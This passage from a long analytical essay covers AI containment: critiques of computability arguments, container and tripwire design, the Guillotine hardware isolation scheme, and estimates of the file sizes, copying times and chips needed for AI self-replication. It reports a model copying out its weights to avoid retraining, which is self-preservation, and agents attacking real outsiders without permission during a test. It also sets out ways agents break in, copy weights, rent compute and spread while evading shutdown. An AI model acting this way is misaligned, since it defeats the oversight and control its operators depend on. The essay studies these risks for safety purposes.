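The proof falls short of its conclusion because of how it defines containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". The last condition is very demanding, because the controller must let every harmless program run as well as stop every harmful one.

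An air gap does not meet that definition, because it blocks harmless and harmful messages alike without predicting which are which. An off switch does not require prediction either. An operator can cut the power after an hour without knowing whether the program would ever have stopped by itself. The theorem therefore does not show that an air gap must leak or that a switch must fail. The proof even relies on isolation in its third step, where T can do no harm because it has no contact with the world. A critic could correctly reply that a real computer is never as isolated as a mathematical abstraction, but that objection concerns physical connections and human behavior, which computability theory does not address.

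The theorem is more relevant to the decision to release. Alfonseca and colleagues introduce it by imagining a perfect box in which experts test a superintelligence and then decide whether to let it out. They are right that no procedure could make that decision perfectly for every possible program. They infer that we will always have some error rate, however small, in judging whether a machine is harmful, but these errors need not lead to harm. A cautious checker could approve only the programs it could prove safe and reject all the others. It would reject many harmless programs, perhaps nearly all the useful ones, but it would never approve a harmful one, provided that whoever wrote it had defined harm correctly.

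CSER makes a different objection, that the theorem is about arbitrary programs while engineers deal with particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, researchers have verified that a working operating system does what its specification requires, even though no method could verify every possible operating system.

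A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved in particular cases, as an example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows. They use the busy beaver to illustrate how hard such questions get. Among very simple programs of a given size, it is the one that writes the most symbols before halting. When their article came out, nobody had settled the case of programs with five internal states, because about 40 of them behaved too irregularly to classify. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that a program two researchers had found in 1989 was the busy beaver for that size. Solving this case took decades, even though the programs are far smaller than any AI system.

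CSER also suggests that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This was more reassuring in 2021 than it is now, because developers routinely let AI agents write and run code, and much of an agent's usefulness comes from that. Developers could withdraw that permission and lose much of this usefulness, or they could run the code under strict limits on time and access. A time limit avoids the halting problem, because anyone can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it for that long.

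Real computers also have finite memory, so in theory a program running on one must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. This is little help in practice, because the number of possible states of a single kilobyte of memory has more than 2,400 digits. Large AI systems are too big and complex for people to predict, and this would be true even without Turing's proof.

The proof also sets aside the difficulty of recognizing harm. Its harmful routine is labelled in advance, so the only uncertainty is whether the program will reach it. Text from an AI system has no such label. The same chemical instructions might cure one person and kill another, depending on who follows them, so a gatekeeper who could solve the halting problem would still not know whether to trust the instructions. CSER accepts that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and may have dangerous unintended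 consequences, and denies only that computability theory makes them so.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They note that people use smartphones every day without proof that no application will set off a nuclear war, and that for practical purposes we are right not to worry. They doubt that the same confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence. That doubt is sensible, but it is based on the system's ability and possible aims, which the theorem does not address.

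### Yampolskiy's broader case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who co-wrote *The AGI Containment Problem*, has argued for years that nobody can fully control a superintelligence. To do so, people would have to understand the system's reasons, predict its actions and verify that it was safe, and he thinks they could do none of these if it were much more capable than they were. The program or person verifying the system could also be mistaken and would need to be checked by another verifier, and so on with no obvious place to stop.

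Yampolskiy also argues that complete control through direct commands is impossible even in theory. Suppose someone orders a perfectly obedient AI to disobey. If it disobeys, it has followed the order, and if it obeys, it has to disobey. The paradox shows that obeying every possible order is an incoherent standard. It has little to do with whether a machine could stop an electrician from cutting its power, since the electrician does not need the machine to obey.

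The reply to the halting argument also applies to much of this broader case. People can confine something they do not fully understand, such as a dangerous virus in a laboratory, and they can switch off a computer without predicting its next output. We cannot infer from the lack of a perfect guarantee how likely a failure is or how bad it would be. Engineers cannot perfectly guarantee that a bridge will stand, but they can still compare the risks of different bridges.

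Yampolskiy's case is still stronger than the theorem when people want to use the system. An operator who only wants to stop a machine from communicating does not have to understand it, but one who intends to follow its advice must understand it or at least have some way to check the advice. A small, trusted program can check some outputs, such as formal mathematical proofs, even if the system that wrote them cannot be trusted. Business strategies, political advice and new medicines are much harder to check, and they are among the things people would most want from a superintelligence.

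Yampolskiy was so pessimistic that in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) he suggested limiting a confined AI to yes-or-no answers, and held that people should never let it out. In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his earlier article, Chalmers praised Yampolskiy's analysis but was not sure that he agreed. He wrote that as the technology advances, someone will probably build an unconfined system of greater than human intelligence, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. If he is right, keeping a well-behaved AI confined forever could mean that the first unconfined system comes from developers who never tried confinement.

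## The view that isolation is worth having as one partial barrier

Chalmers's worry concerns permanent confinement, which supporters of the middle position do not propose. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, agree with Vinge and other critics that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety". They want it for the period when developers do not yet understand the abilities and aims of what they have built. A barrier that would eventually fail can still be worth having during that period if it holds long enough for the developers to gain that understanding, or if it limits the damage from an accident.

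### What a container is for

Babcock and colleagues hope that the lasting solution will be an AI that learns what people value and acts to further it (value learning), and that helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them (corrigibility). Such a system would not need a container. But developers seldom get complicated software right at the first attempt, and a highly capable system with faulty goals might not allow them a second. A container is meant to let them survive failed attempts.

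Developers learn about a system mainly by testing it, and the tests can be dangerous. To show why, Babcock and colleagues imagined in 2016 a very capable AI trained to get high scores in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs that let them raise the score to the largest number the game can store, 2³¹ − 1. An AI rewarded only for its score would treat such bugs as ordinary features of its world. It would have the same reason to explore any flaws in the computer running the game, so it would need a container even though its goal is harmless.

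Babcock and colleagues set six requirements for a container, and blocking internet access meets only part of one of them. The container should close every channel the developers did not intend, including radio interference and data left on a disk by an earlier test. It should also stop the AI from altering log files, so that a programmer who inspects the system sees the computation that took place. The third requirement is reliable tripwires, which are automatic checks that halt the system if it goes where it should not. An AI with full control of its hardware might remove them, so the container has to keep them out of the AI's reach and hide their details from it.

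The other three requirements resemble good laboratory practice. Developers should be able to repeat a test and get the same result, return the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and keep simultaneous experiments from communicating with one another.

These requirements would matter even if the AI never tried to leave, because developers who misread a test may release a dangerous system themselves. But they do not solve the problem of Bostrom's treacherous turn, because even an accurate log records only how a system behaved in the box. The log would be more useful if researchers could also read the system's aims from its internal state. A sound container would at least let them inspect that state without interference.

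### Why several weak layers can help

Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws for the main sandboxing and virtual machine products. Every product they checked had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think any of them could withstand a system more intelligent than people. They therefore recommended combining several kinds of barrier, so that no single flaw would open them all, and adding detectors to catch attempted breaches. The detectors would ideally be in the outer layers, where the AI would find it harder to study them.

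Suppose an AI can get through each of five layers but has a 30% chance of setting off an alarm at each one. If the chances are independent, it gets through all five unnoticed only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Although none of the layers stops the AI, its developers learn of the attempt about 83% of the time. The 30% figure is invented. The calculation is also too optimistic if one flaw can silence several alarms, so the layers need to differ from one another.

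An alarm also has to reach someone who can act on it quickly. An extra hour's warning helps little if a company needs a week of meetings to decide whether to disconnect a system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, advises developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and to keep researching better ones.

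### An AI that only answers questions

Developers can limit what an AI does as well as what it is connected to. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examine the Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. An oracle might be extremely intelligent, but it would not control any bank accounts or machinery.

The restriction puts a person between the AI's output and its effects. An agent with permission to order ingredients and hire a laboratory could start making a new drug before anyone had read its plan, but an oracle could only recommend the plan. This gives people time to notice a mistake, but it also makes an oracle slower and more expensive to use.

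Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, lists traps, social engineering (manipulating people to get round security) and dependence on the oracle among the remaining dangers. Dependence can arise without hostile intent. For example, a ministry that had followed an oracle's advice for ten years might no longer employ anyone able to check it.

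The companion paper nevertheless concludes that oracles are "strictly safer than general AIs", and that developers can add further precautions. This seems right if the same people run the same system either way, since an oracle has fewer ways to act. It is less certain when comparing different projects, since an oracle's owners might take less care with it, or trust it more, because it can only talk.

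### Isolation built into the hardware

The most detailed recent design for a box is *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025). It starts from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and controls their use of the hardware. An ordinary hypervisor shares processors and memory with the programs it supervises, so traces of its work can leak to them. Lampson noticed a similar problem with supervisors in 1973.

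Guillotine would physically separate the model from the hypervisor. The model's code would run on its own processor cores, which would have no wiring to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores could pause the model's cores, read or change their memory, and cut their power. Any request the model made to a network, a disk or a GPU would go through the hypervisor, which could record or refuse it. The hardware would also prevent the model's cores from creating new executable code, to stop the system from rewriting itself while it ran, so an agent that writes programs for customers would presumably have to run them somewhere else.

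Around the electronics, Mickens and colleagues would add physical fail-safes of the kind that engineers build into nuclear power plants. The design has six levels of isolation:

1. **Standard.** The model can receive any input and send any output through the monitored channels.
2. **Probation.** The hypervisor restricts some of those channels, records more of what passes through them, or both.
3. **Severed.** The model has no working channels, but its processors stay on so that people can examine it.
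4. **Offline.** The processors lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables in a way that people can reverse.
5. **Decapitation.** The system damages its own cables, so that someone has to replace them before the model can run again.
6. **Immolation.** Fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or some other physical means destroys the hardware.

Guillotine's intermediate levels are probably its most useful part. An operator whose only choices were normal service and flooding a data centre would probably wait too long. With intermediate levels, the operator could respond to a slight suspicion by restricting a few channels, then go further if the evidence of a problem grew stronger.

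The software could tighten the isolation on its own but could not loosen it. Loosening it would take the agreement of five of the seven administrators, while any three could tighten it. An AI that had won over four administrators therefore could not free itself or stop the other three from shutting it down. The hypervisor and the administrators' console would also exchange regular signals, and the system would go offline if the signals stopped.

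Mickens and colleagues designed Guillotine but did not build or test it. The design relies on a detector that decides when a model is misbehaving. They sketch several ways the detector might work, but otherwise treat it as a separate component and assume operators can trust it. At the standard level, where the model can send any output, containment depends almost entirely on this detector. Recognising harmful output is as hard here as in the argument about computability. Guillotine is more convincing as a plan for responding once somebody knows something is wrong.

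### What isolation costs

Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make a model more expensive to run. They want the law to require it for models that pose systemic risks, with inspectors visiting the sites much as they do under nuclear weapons treaties. They also suggest reducing a company's legal liability for accidents if it followed best practice. Both ideas assume that few companies would pay for this much isolation voluntarily.

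Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2016 that earlier containment proposals seemed too burdensome for competitive projects, so they sorted the options by how much they would burden a project. Light containment is about as much trouble for developers as using a software library, and putting the off button within easy reach takes almost no effort. Medium containment noticeably affects the system's performance or makes it harder to develop. Heavy containment, such as allowing only multiple-choice answers, makes the system much less useful. They thought light containment was enough for the research of the time, and that developers were unlikely to adopt anything more. They did not expect it to be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves.

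The main objection to this middle position is that isolation makes a model less useful. An isolated model cannot search the web, book a flight or serve remote customers. If one company isolates its model and a rival does not, the rival has the more useful product and can spend the revenue on developing a better one. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it could only answer messages, which made it fairly close to an oracle. OpenAI began giving it web browsing about four months later.

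Researchers in a laboratory face the same pressure. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that a researcher might break something essential to security to get round an inconvenient limitation. A highly restrictive container may therefore be less secure in practice than a less restrictive one that people are willing to use, so designers need to know which tools the researchers rely on.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) gives a specific example of this drawback. A US official who pays for Anthropic's Claude at home told Vincent they get as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, which offered no way to build agents, connect other software to the models or use them inside an email inbox.

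This is one person's estimate, and it compares different models as well as different restrictions. GenAI.mil is not air-gapped, so the example mainly shows how much a system's usefulness depends on access and permissions. Many people still use it, as Kelley (2026) reported in July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, though employees may have few alternatives for official work. The Pentagon also seems to want fewer limits. A Navy photograph with Vincent's article shows members of the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors to build AI agents in July.

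### What developers and buyers were doing in 2026

The objection that isolation costs too much has largely proved correct for products sold to the general public. Developers sell agents that browse the web, write and run code, and work inside customers' accounts, a service that no leading company could offer from behind an air gap. Developers still limit these agents with sandboxes and permissions, but those measures are light containment at most.

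Developers have more freedom with models they have not released. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the companies. One option under discussion was to keep frontier models for internal use only. Some people wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

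A model can have commercial value even if it is only used internally. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Other people could read the proof without access to the model. Mills reports a similar idea for business, in which companies would keep their best models internal and sell products based on them in fields such as science. This would weaken the objection about cost, at least for customers who want results and do not need an agent of their own.

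Keeping a model internal would do much less for containment, because it limits who can use the model but not what the model can reach. A model that helps with AI research may work inside the company's own code and computers, close to the files that hold its weights. The sources told Mills that the newest models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Unreleased models also carried out the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself.

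Anthropic's reply is right about the risk from the model, although internal use keeps criminals and careless customers away from it. Mills's sources also describe rapid advances in the models' ability to do AI research. By the standard Babcock and colleagues set in 2016, developers of such systems should by now be considering more than light containment. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profits first.

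Governments buy isolated AI to keep secrets. Los Alamos had an OpenAI model on a classified network in 2025. By September 2026, according to Vincent, the Pentagon was using commercial frontier models in its classified systems and had moved about 90% of that work from Anthropic to other suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wanted several suppliers because the leading model might change every month. However, classified networks are not necessarily air-gapped.

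Google sells an air-gapped version of Gemini. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash among the services that the Defense Department has provisionally authorised at Impact Level 6, which covers information classified up to Secret. Google Cloud also advertises that the product is authorised for Top Secret missions. Authorisation does not show how widely a product is used, but Google Cloud mentions existing air-gapped customers in a 2026 announcement. Cirrascale, a company that hosts AI hardware, offers Gemini to regulated industries in "connected or fully air-gapped environments" and promises no loss of capability. That may be true of the model itself, but an agent behind an air gap cannot look things up online or email a customer.

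These sales weaken the claim that competition will always put an end to isolation, since some customers will pay for it and accept a less useful system. But they are paying to keep their data in, and an air gap built for that purpose may not protect test results or tripwires from the AI. It also isolates only one copy of the model, while others may be running online for other customers. Installing the model in a customer's building creates another site where someone has to guard the weights, and buyers who want the latest model will need people to carry each new version across the gap.

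Government deployments therefore show that isolation can be practical and can have a market, but not that developers would isolate a model because they feared it. To do that, developers would need either customers who demanded isolation or a rule that also applied to their competitors.

### Isolating the targets instead

Another proposal is to put barriers around the things an AI might attack. Operators would isolate the controls of power grids, water systems and weapons, and protect the passwords and keys that give access to them. Unlike a box around the AI, this could work against an AI whose developer never tried to confine it. It would also offer some protection from criminals using an open-weight model.

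In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater make the case for protecting critical infrastructure this way. They argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and they want engineers to build defences on those limits. They describe an imaginary AI called AIvan that tries to intercept a message between two people. As AIvan becomes more capable, the people move their secret keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, adopt stronger encryption and finally use a one-time pad.

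A one-time pad is an example of a limit on what intelligence can do. The sender combines the message with a secret key that is completely random, at least as long as the message, and never reused. If the message is a single bit, the sender flips it when the key is 1 and leaves it unchanged when the key is 0. An eavesdropper who sees a 1 knows that either the message was 1 and the key 0, or the message was 0 and the key 1. The two keys are equally likely, so the eavesdropper learns nothing about the message. The same reasoning applies to every bit of a longer message. A more intelligent AI cannot do any better, because the encrypted text contains no information about what the message says, only about how long it may be.

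But this protects the message only while the key stays secret, and people have to make, carry and store the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that an AI might try to persuade those people to help it. They think an AI that relied on persuasion would risk detection, because the attempt could fail, and that requiring several people to authorise an action would make persuasion even harder.

Critics object that human attackers have already beaten many of the safeguards that RAND recommends. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached industrial equipment behind an air gap. Critics therefore see little reason to expect the same safeguards to stop a superintelligence. Protecting the many possible targets, from nuclear weapons and power stations to food supplies and self-driving cars, could also take years, which might be too long if AI improved very quickly. An AI that discovered new science might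 also attack in a way that nobody had thought to guard against.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater's best answer is that they never promised perfect protection. Every layer makes an attacker use more time, computing power or energy, and increases the chance that someone will notice. This is a good reply to the point about past failures, since a lock that some burglars can pick may still be worth fitting, but it does not address the number of targets. Protecting one message between two people is little evidence that a whole country's infrastructure can be protected, because that infrastructure has thousands of owners and must keep accepting commands to work. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call their position a hypothesis that still needs testing.

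Isolating the targets also creates extra work, because a company that disconnects its pumps from the network may have to send someone out to adjust them. But disconnecting them would also protect the company against ordinary hackers straight away, so it could decide the work was worthwhile even if it had no opinion about superintelligence.

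## How much hardware and power a running copy needs

Mueller doubts that an AI could do without its data centre, and O'Reilly doubts that one could move between machines without anyone noticing. Both doubts depend on how big a single running copy is. Two short formulas give a good estimate for any model whose number of parameters is public. (The parameters are the individual numbers in its weights.)

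### File size, copying time and chips

A byte is eight bits, so the size of the weights file is:

*file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. Rounding the numbers to eight or four bits halves or quarters the file, usually at some cost in accuracy. The shortest time in which anyone could copy the file is:

*copying time in seconds = file size in bits ÷ link speed in bits per second*

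A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per parameter and 13.5 GB at four bits. A link of one gigabit per second, which is ordinary inside a company, could transfer the larger file in about seven minutes and the smaller one in under two. A home connection that uploads at ten megabits per second would need twelve hours for the larger file and three hours for the smaller one.

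The larger model Palisade Research tested has 122 billion parameters and a file size of about 119 GB, or roughly eight bits per parameter. Copying the file at one gigabit per second takes about 16 minutes.

The leading closed models are harder to assess because their developers seldom publish their sizes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists open-weight models of 27 billion to one trillion parameters but gives no figure for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4. If we assume a leading model has two trillion parameters at eight bits each, its file is two terabytes and takes about 4.4 hours to copy at the same speed.

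To run at a useful speed, the whole file has to fit in the memory of the chips. The H100, a common data-centre chip made by Nvidia, has 80 GB of memory and draws up to about 700 watts. Dividing the file size by 80 GB gives the smallest number of chips that could hold the weights:

| Model | Bits per parameter | File size | Copying time at 1 Gbit/s | Fewest 80 GB chips | Power of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
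| 27 billion parameters | 16 | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 1 | 0.7 kW |
| 27 billion parameters | 4 | 13.5 GB | under 2 minutes | 1 | 0.7 kW |
| 122 billion parameters | about 8 | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2 | 1.4 kW |
| 2 trillion parameters (assumed) | 8 | 2,000 GB | 4.4 hours | 25 | 17.5 kW |

These are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Operators usually buy such chips in servers of eight, so the largest model would probably occupy four servers. Including their fans and ordinary processors, these can draw about 40 kilowatts, roughly the same as six home chargers for electric cars.

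Memory is often a tighter limit than arithmetic. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each fragment of text. Hunyuan-A13B, one of the models that Liu and colleagues list, has 80 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time. It needs only about as much arithmetic as a 13-billion-parameter model, but the chips still have to hold all 80 billion parameters, so this design doesn't make a model any easier to hide in a small machine.

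A site that trains a leading model has far more hardware than a single running copy needs. One with 100,000 chips has 4,000 times as many as the assumed two-trillion-parameter model needs, and at 700 watts each they draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. The electricity used by a single copy of even a very large model would be hard to notice within that load.

Even the smallest of these files is still far larger than a classic worm. Slammer, which spread across the internet in January 2003, was 376 bytes long, and the 119 GB model is more than 300 million times larger.

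### Palisade's experiment

The copying times in the table apply only once somebody has arranged the transfer and prepared the receiving machine. In May 2026, Palisade Research published measurements of how often AI agents could do all of this, including the copying, themselves.

Most runs used two software containers on one server to stand in for two separate machines. One held the agent, and the other held a web application that the researchers had built with a single security flaw. The researchers gave the agent one instruction and no further help. It had to break into the second machine and set up a working model there, together with the software that runs the model and the program that lets it act as an agent. The researchers counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

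The 122-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse the task, or 19%. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48, or 33%. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance, but the smaller model can clearly do the task at least some of the time.

These percentages leave out refusals. The 122-billion-parameter model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7% of all runs, compared with 27% for the smaller model. Leaving refusals out makes sense when assessing the risk from criminals, who can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. The lower figures are more relevant to the risk of a model spreading on its own initiative.

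Palisade Research also tested closed models. Claude Opus 4.6 runs on its developer's servers and could not reach its own weights, so the researchers had it install the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. It succeeded in 81% of the runs it did not refuse. This is good evidence that Claude had the skills to install a large model, but weak evidence that it could have moved its own weights, which were presumably much better guarded.

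In 2025, moving a large file and getting it to run was a real obstacle even for an agent that had already broken in. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but copied the weights in only eight and got a working model in two. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, copied the weights in 35 of 36 runs and got a working model in 29. By early 2026, the obstacle had mostly disappeared for the best model in the test.

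Size still caused some trouble for the open-weight models. When one failed after starting the copying stage, it was usually because the transfer timed out or the agent ran out of space in its context window. Better software around the model could probably reduce both problems.

In a separate test, the researchers rented four machines from three cloud providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with a single instruction. It broke into the second and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

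The chain shows that copies can make further copies over real distances, but it doesn't show that they do so reliably. In the container tests, the 122-billion-parameter model's success rate fell to 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. The targets at those steps had different flaws, so it is hard to tell whether the copies were worse than the original.

Palisade Research reports that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes overall. Infections by the Slammer worm spread hundreds of times faster, doubling about every 8.5 seconds at first. But many organisations take much longer than an hour to notice an intruder, so an AI could copy itself before anyone tried to shut it down.

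### Easy targets and scarce chips

The experiment's targets were much easier than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and none of the defences a company would normally add, such as intruder-detection software. Once the agent had broken into the application, it also had an unusually short route to controlling the whole machine. The researchers named the target in advance, so the agent did not have to find it.

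A model with 27 billion parameters needs a server with a suitable chip, and few servers reachable from the internet have one. Palisade Research thinks the main bottleneck to spreading outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable, suitably equipped and badly secured. It did not test this step, so we can't infer from its 33% success rate against prepared targets how fast a model would spread in the world, or whether it would spread at all.

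An agent with money could avoid much of this difficulty by renting a machine. Palisade Research puts the rental price of a chip that can run the 27-billion-parameter model at $1 to $2 an hour, and of the pair of chips for the larger model at $5 to $8. A copy of the smaller model would therefore cost roughly $730 to $1,460 a month. Many people earn more than that online through freelance work or fraud.

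*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, analyses this kind of case, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. For such an agent, earning money and passing as a customer matter at least as much as skill at breaking into computers. Renting hardware leaves a trail of accounts and payments, though, and the hosting company can end the contract at any time.

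The cost also rises quickly with model size. At the same hourly price per chip, the 25 chips for the assumed two-trillion-parameter model would cost $62 to $100 an hour, or $45,000 to $73,000 a month. A successful company could easily afford this, but an agent earning money from odd jobs probably could not.

### Sharing scarce chips

A worm does not need a complete model on every machine. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one that kept the model on a few well-equipped machines. On the others, it installed only a small program that sent queries to a copy of the model elsewhere. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80 GB chip.

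The researchers released the worm on an isolated network that imitated a company's. The network had 33 virtual machines, only five of which counted as having AI chips. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm installed itself on an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. It worked out a separate approach for each machine, whereas older worms carry a fixed set of attacks that people can block by repairing the flaws those attacks use.

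In these runs, a shared pool of chips did all the model's computing, so the worm never had to set up the model on a new machine. Guan and colleagues tested that step separately, on machines with real AI chips. Given access to such a machine, the worm installed the model and started a working copy of itself in 68.8% of 32 attempts. This result is more useful for the argument about size because it measures the step that a large file makes difficult.

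The worm's model kept making mistakes when it tried to install software by itself, so the researchers wrote tools that handled most of the process. With these tools, the worm copied its program to 88% of the machines it had taken over in the main runs. Every machine on the network had at least one planted flaw, and none ran defensive software. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a skilled criminal could build than of what an AI agent would do alone.

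Sharing the model makes it easier for the worm to spread but also makes the worm more dependent on the machines with chips that can run the model. If one of these machines goes down, the worm sends its queries to another, and Guan and colleagues conclude that it has no single point of failure. But on a network with only five such machines and no outside help, if defenders knew which machines to look for and disabled all five, the remaining copies could not plan anything new.

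### Very cheap hardware

The Anthropic study of cheap connected devices instead looked for ways to do without data-centre chips. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the 26-billion-parameter model they wanted to run, so they divided its layers among the boxes, which passed their results along over a local network.

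The whole setup cost $825 and produced 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes, and an agent that needs 100,000 tokens to plan and carry out a job would take about three days. The model on the boxes could in principle produce the same text as one on an expensive chip, but it would be too slow to react to a defender who changed a password the same afternoon.

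In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect a replicator on such devices to take days to double its numbers. Unlike older malware, it could work out for itself how to use an unfamiliar device. In their tests, a model with nine billion parameters got a model of similar size running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them.

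The much stronger GLM-5.2 did combine them. According to 华尔街见闻, it spread a model to all eight machines on an isolated network in four of five runs, and to seven in the other. But it spread a separate model with only eight billion parameters, whereas GLM-4.7, an earlier model in GLM-5.2's series, has 358 billion. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the researchers had also simplified the test by removing some security steps.

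Notes may help smaller models catch up. When one generation of copies passed its notes on fixing problems to the next, the rate of successful installations rose from 45% to as much as 84%.

### The separate skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, also tracks the abilities a model would need to replicate itself. Its test set, RepliBench, tests these abilities in separate tasks, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

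The models did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. This fits the results for Claude Opus 4, which usually failed after it had broken in. It also suggests that models could rent a machine before they could run a large model on it undisturbed.

A model's score on separate tasks overstates its chance of completing them all in a row. If replication took four steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), assuming the chances were independent and it could not retry. An agent that could retry without alerting anyone would do much better, so its chance of success depends on how many attempts it gets before someone notices, as well as on its skill.

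AISI judged in 2025 that models released up to October of that year were unlikely to succeed at self-replication in real conditions. In Palisade's test, the success rate of Anthropic's best model then rose from 16% in November 2025 to 81% in February 2026, so AISI's judgement is not a reliable guide to the models of late 2026.

AISI also found no sign that models tried to copy themselves spontaneously. Its results measure ability, and a model may never attempt what it can do unless asked. But the lack of attempts in tests is limited evidence, because certain situations can prompt them. Palisade Research cites an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus had learned from its training documents that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the chance, it copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

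In July 2026, during a routine AISI test on a cybersecurity challenge, agents acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Attacking outsiders is different from self-copying, so the incident doesn't overturn the earlier finding, but it does weaken the hope that agents will stay within their instructions when nobody has told them to leave. AISI's security team discovered the problem through unusual data transfers leaving its systems and contained it within about an hour of the discovery.

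### Spreading without its own weights

A model's size is an obstacle when an agent has to move the model to spread. An agent can also spread by running on a model that is already available somewhere else.

In some of Palisade's runs, the agent noticed that the Qwen model was publicly available and, without anyone suggesting it, downloaded the model to the new machine from Hugging Face, an online library of models, instead of copying it from the old one. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often. An agent running on an open-weight model therefore only has to move its instructions and software, which are small, and can leave the large model file behind.

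A closed model could use the same route to set up a successor by leaving its own weights behind and giving its instructions to a public model. The successor would probably be less capable, so this would be a poor way for a superintelligence to escape with its abilities intact. The successor could still cause trouble if the public model was good enough for the task.

An agent can also use a model that somebody else runs. The Alignment Forum essay *Personality self-replicators* discusses OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a long-running agent and became very popular in early 2026. An OpenClaw agent sends its requests over the internet to a company that runs the model. Everything that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another is stored in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes.

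To copy itself, such an agent only has to rent or borrow a small server, install the public software, and upload its text files. In the essay's example, a user called Alice asks her agent to copy itself, and it does so through her hosting account while she sleeps. Uploading even a megabyte of notes takes about a second on a slow home connection, while uploading a model of 500 billion parameters at 16 bits would take more than nine days.

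An agent this small depends more on other people. The company that runs the model can refuse the agent's requests, the hosting company can close its server, and payment companies can cut off its money. But each may have trouble telling a runaway agent from the many ordinary programs that send questions to a language model, and the agent could switch to another provider. If the agent needs one of the few closed models that can do a difficult job, that model's developer can stop it without finding its server, as long as the developer can recognise the agent's account.

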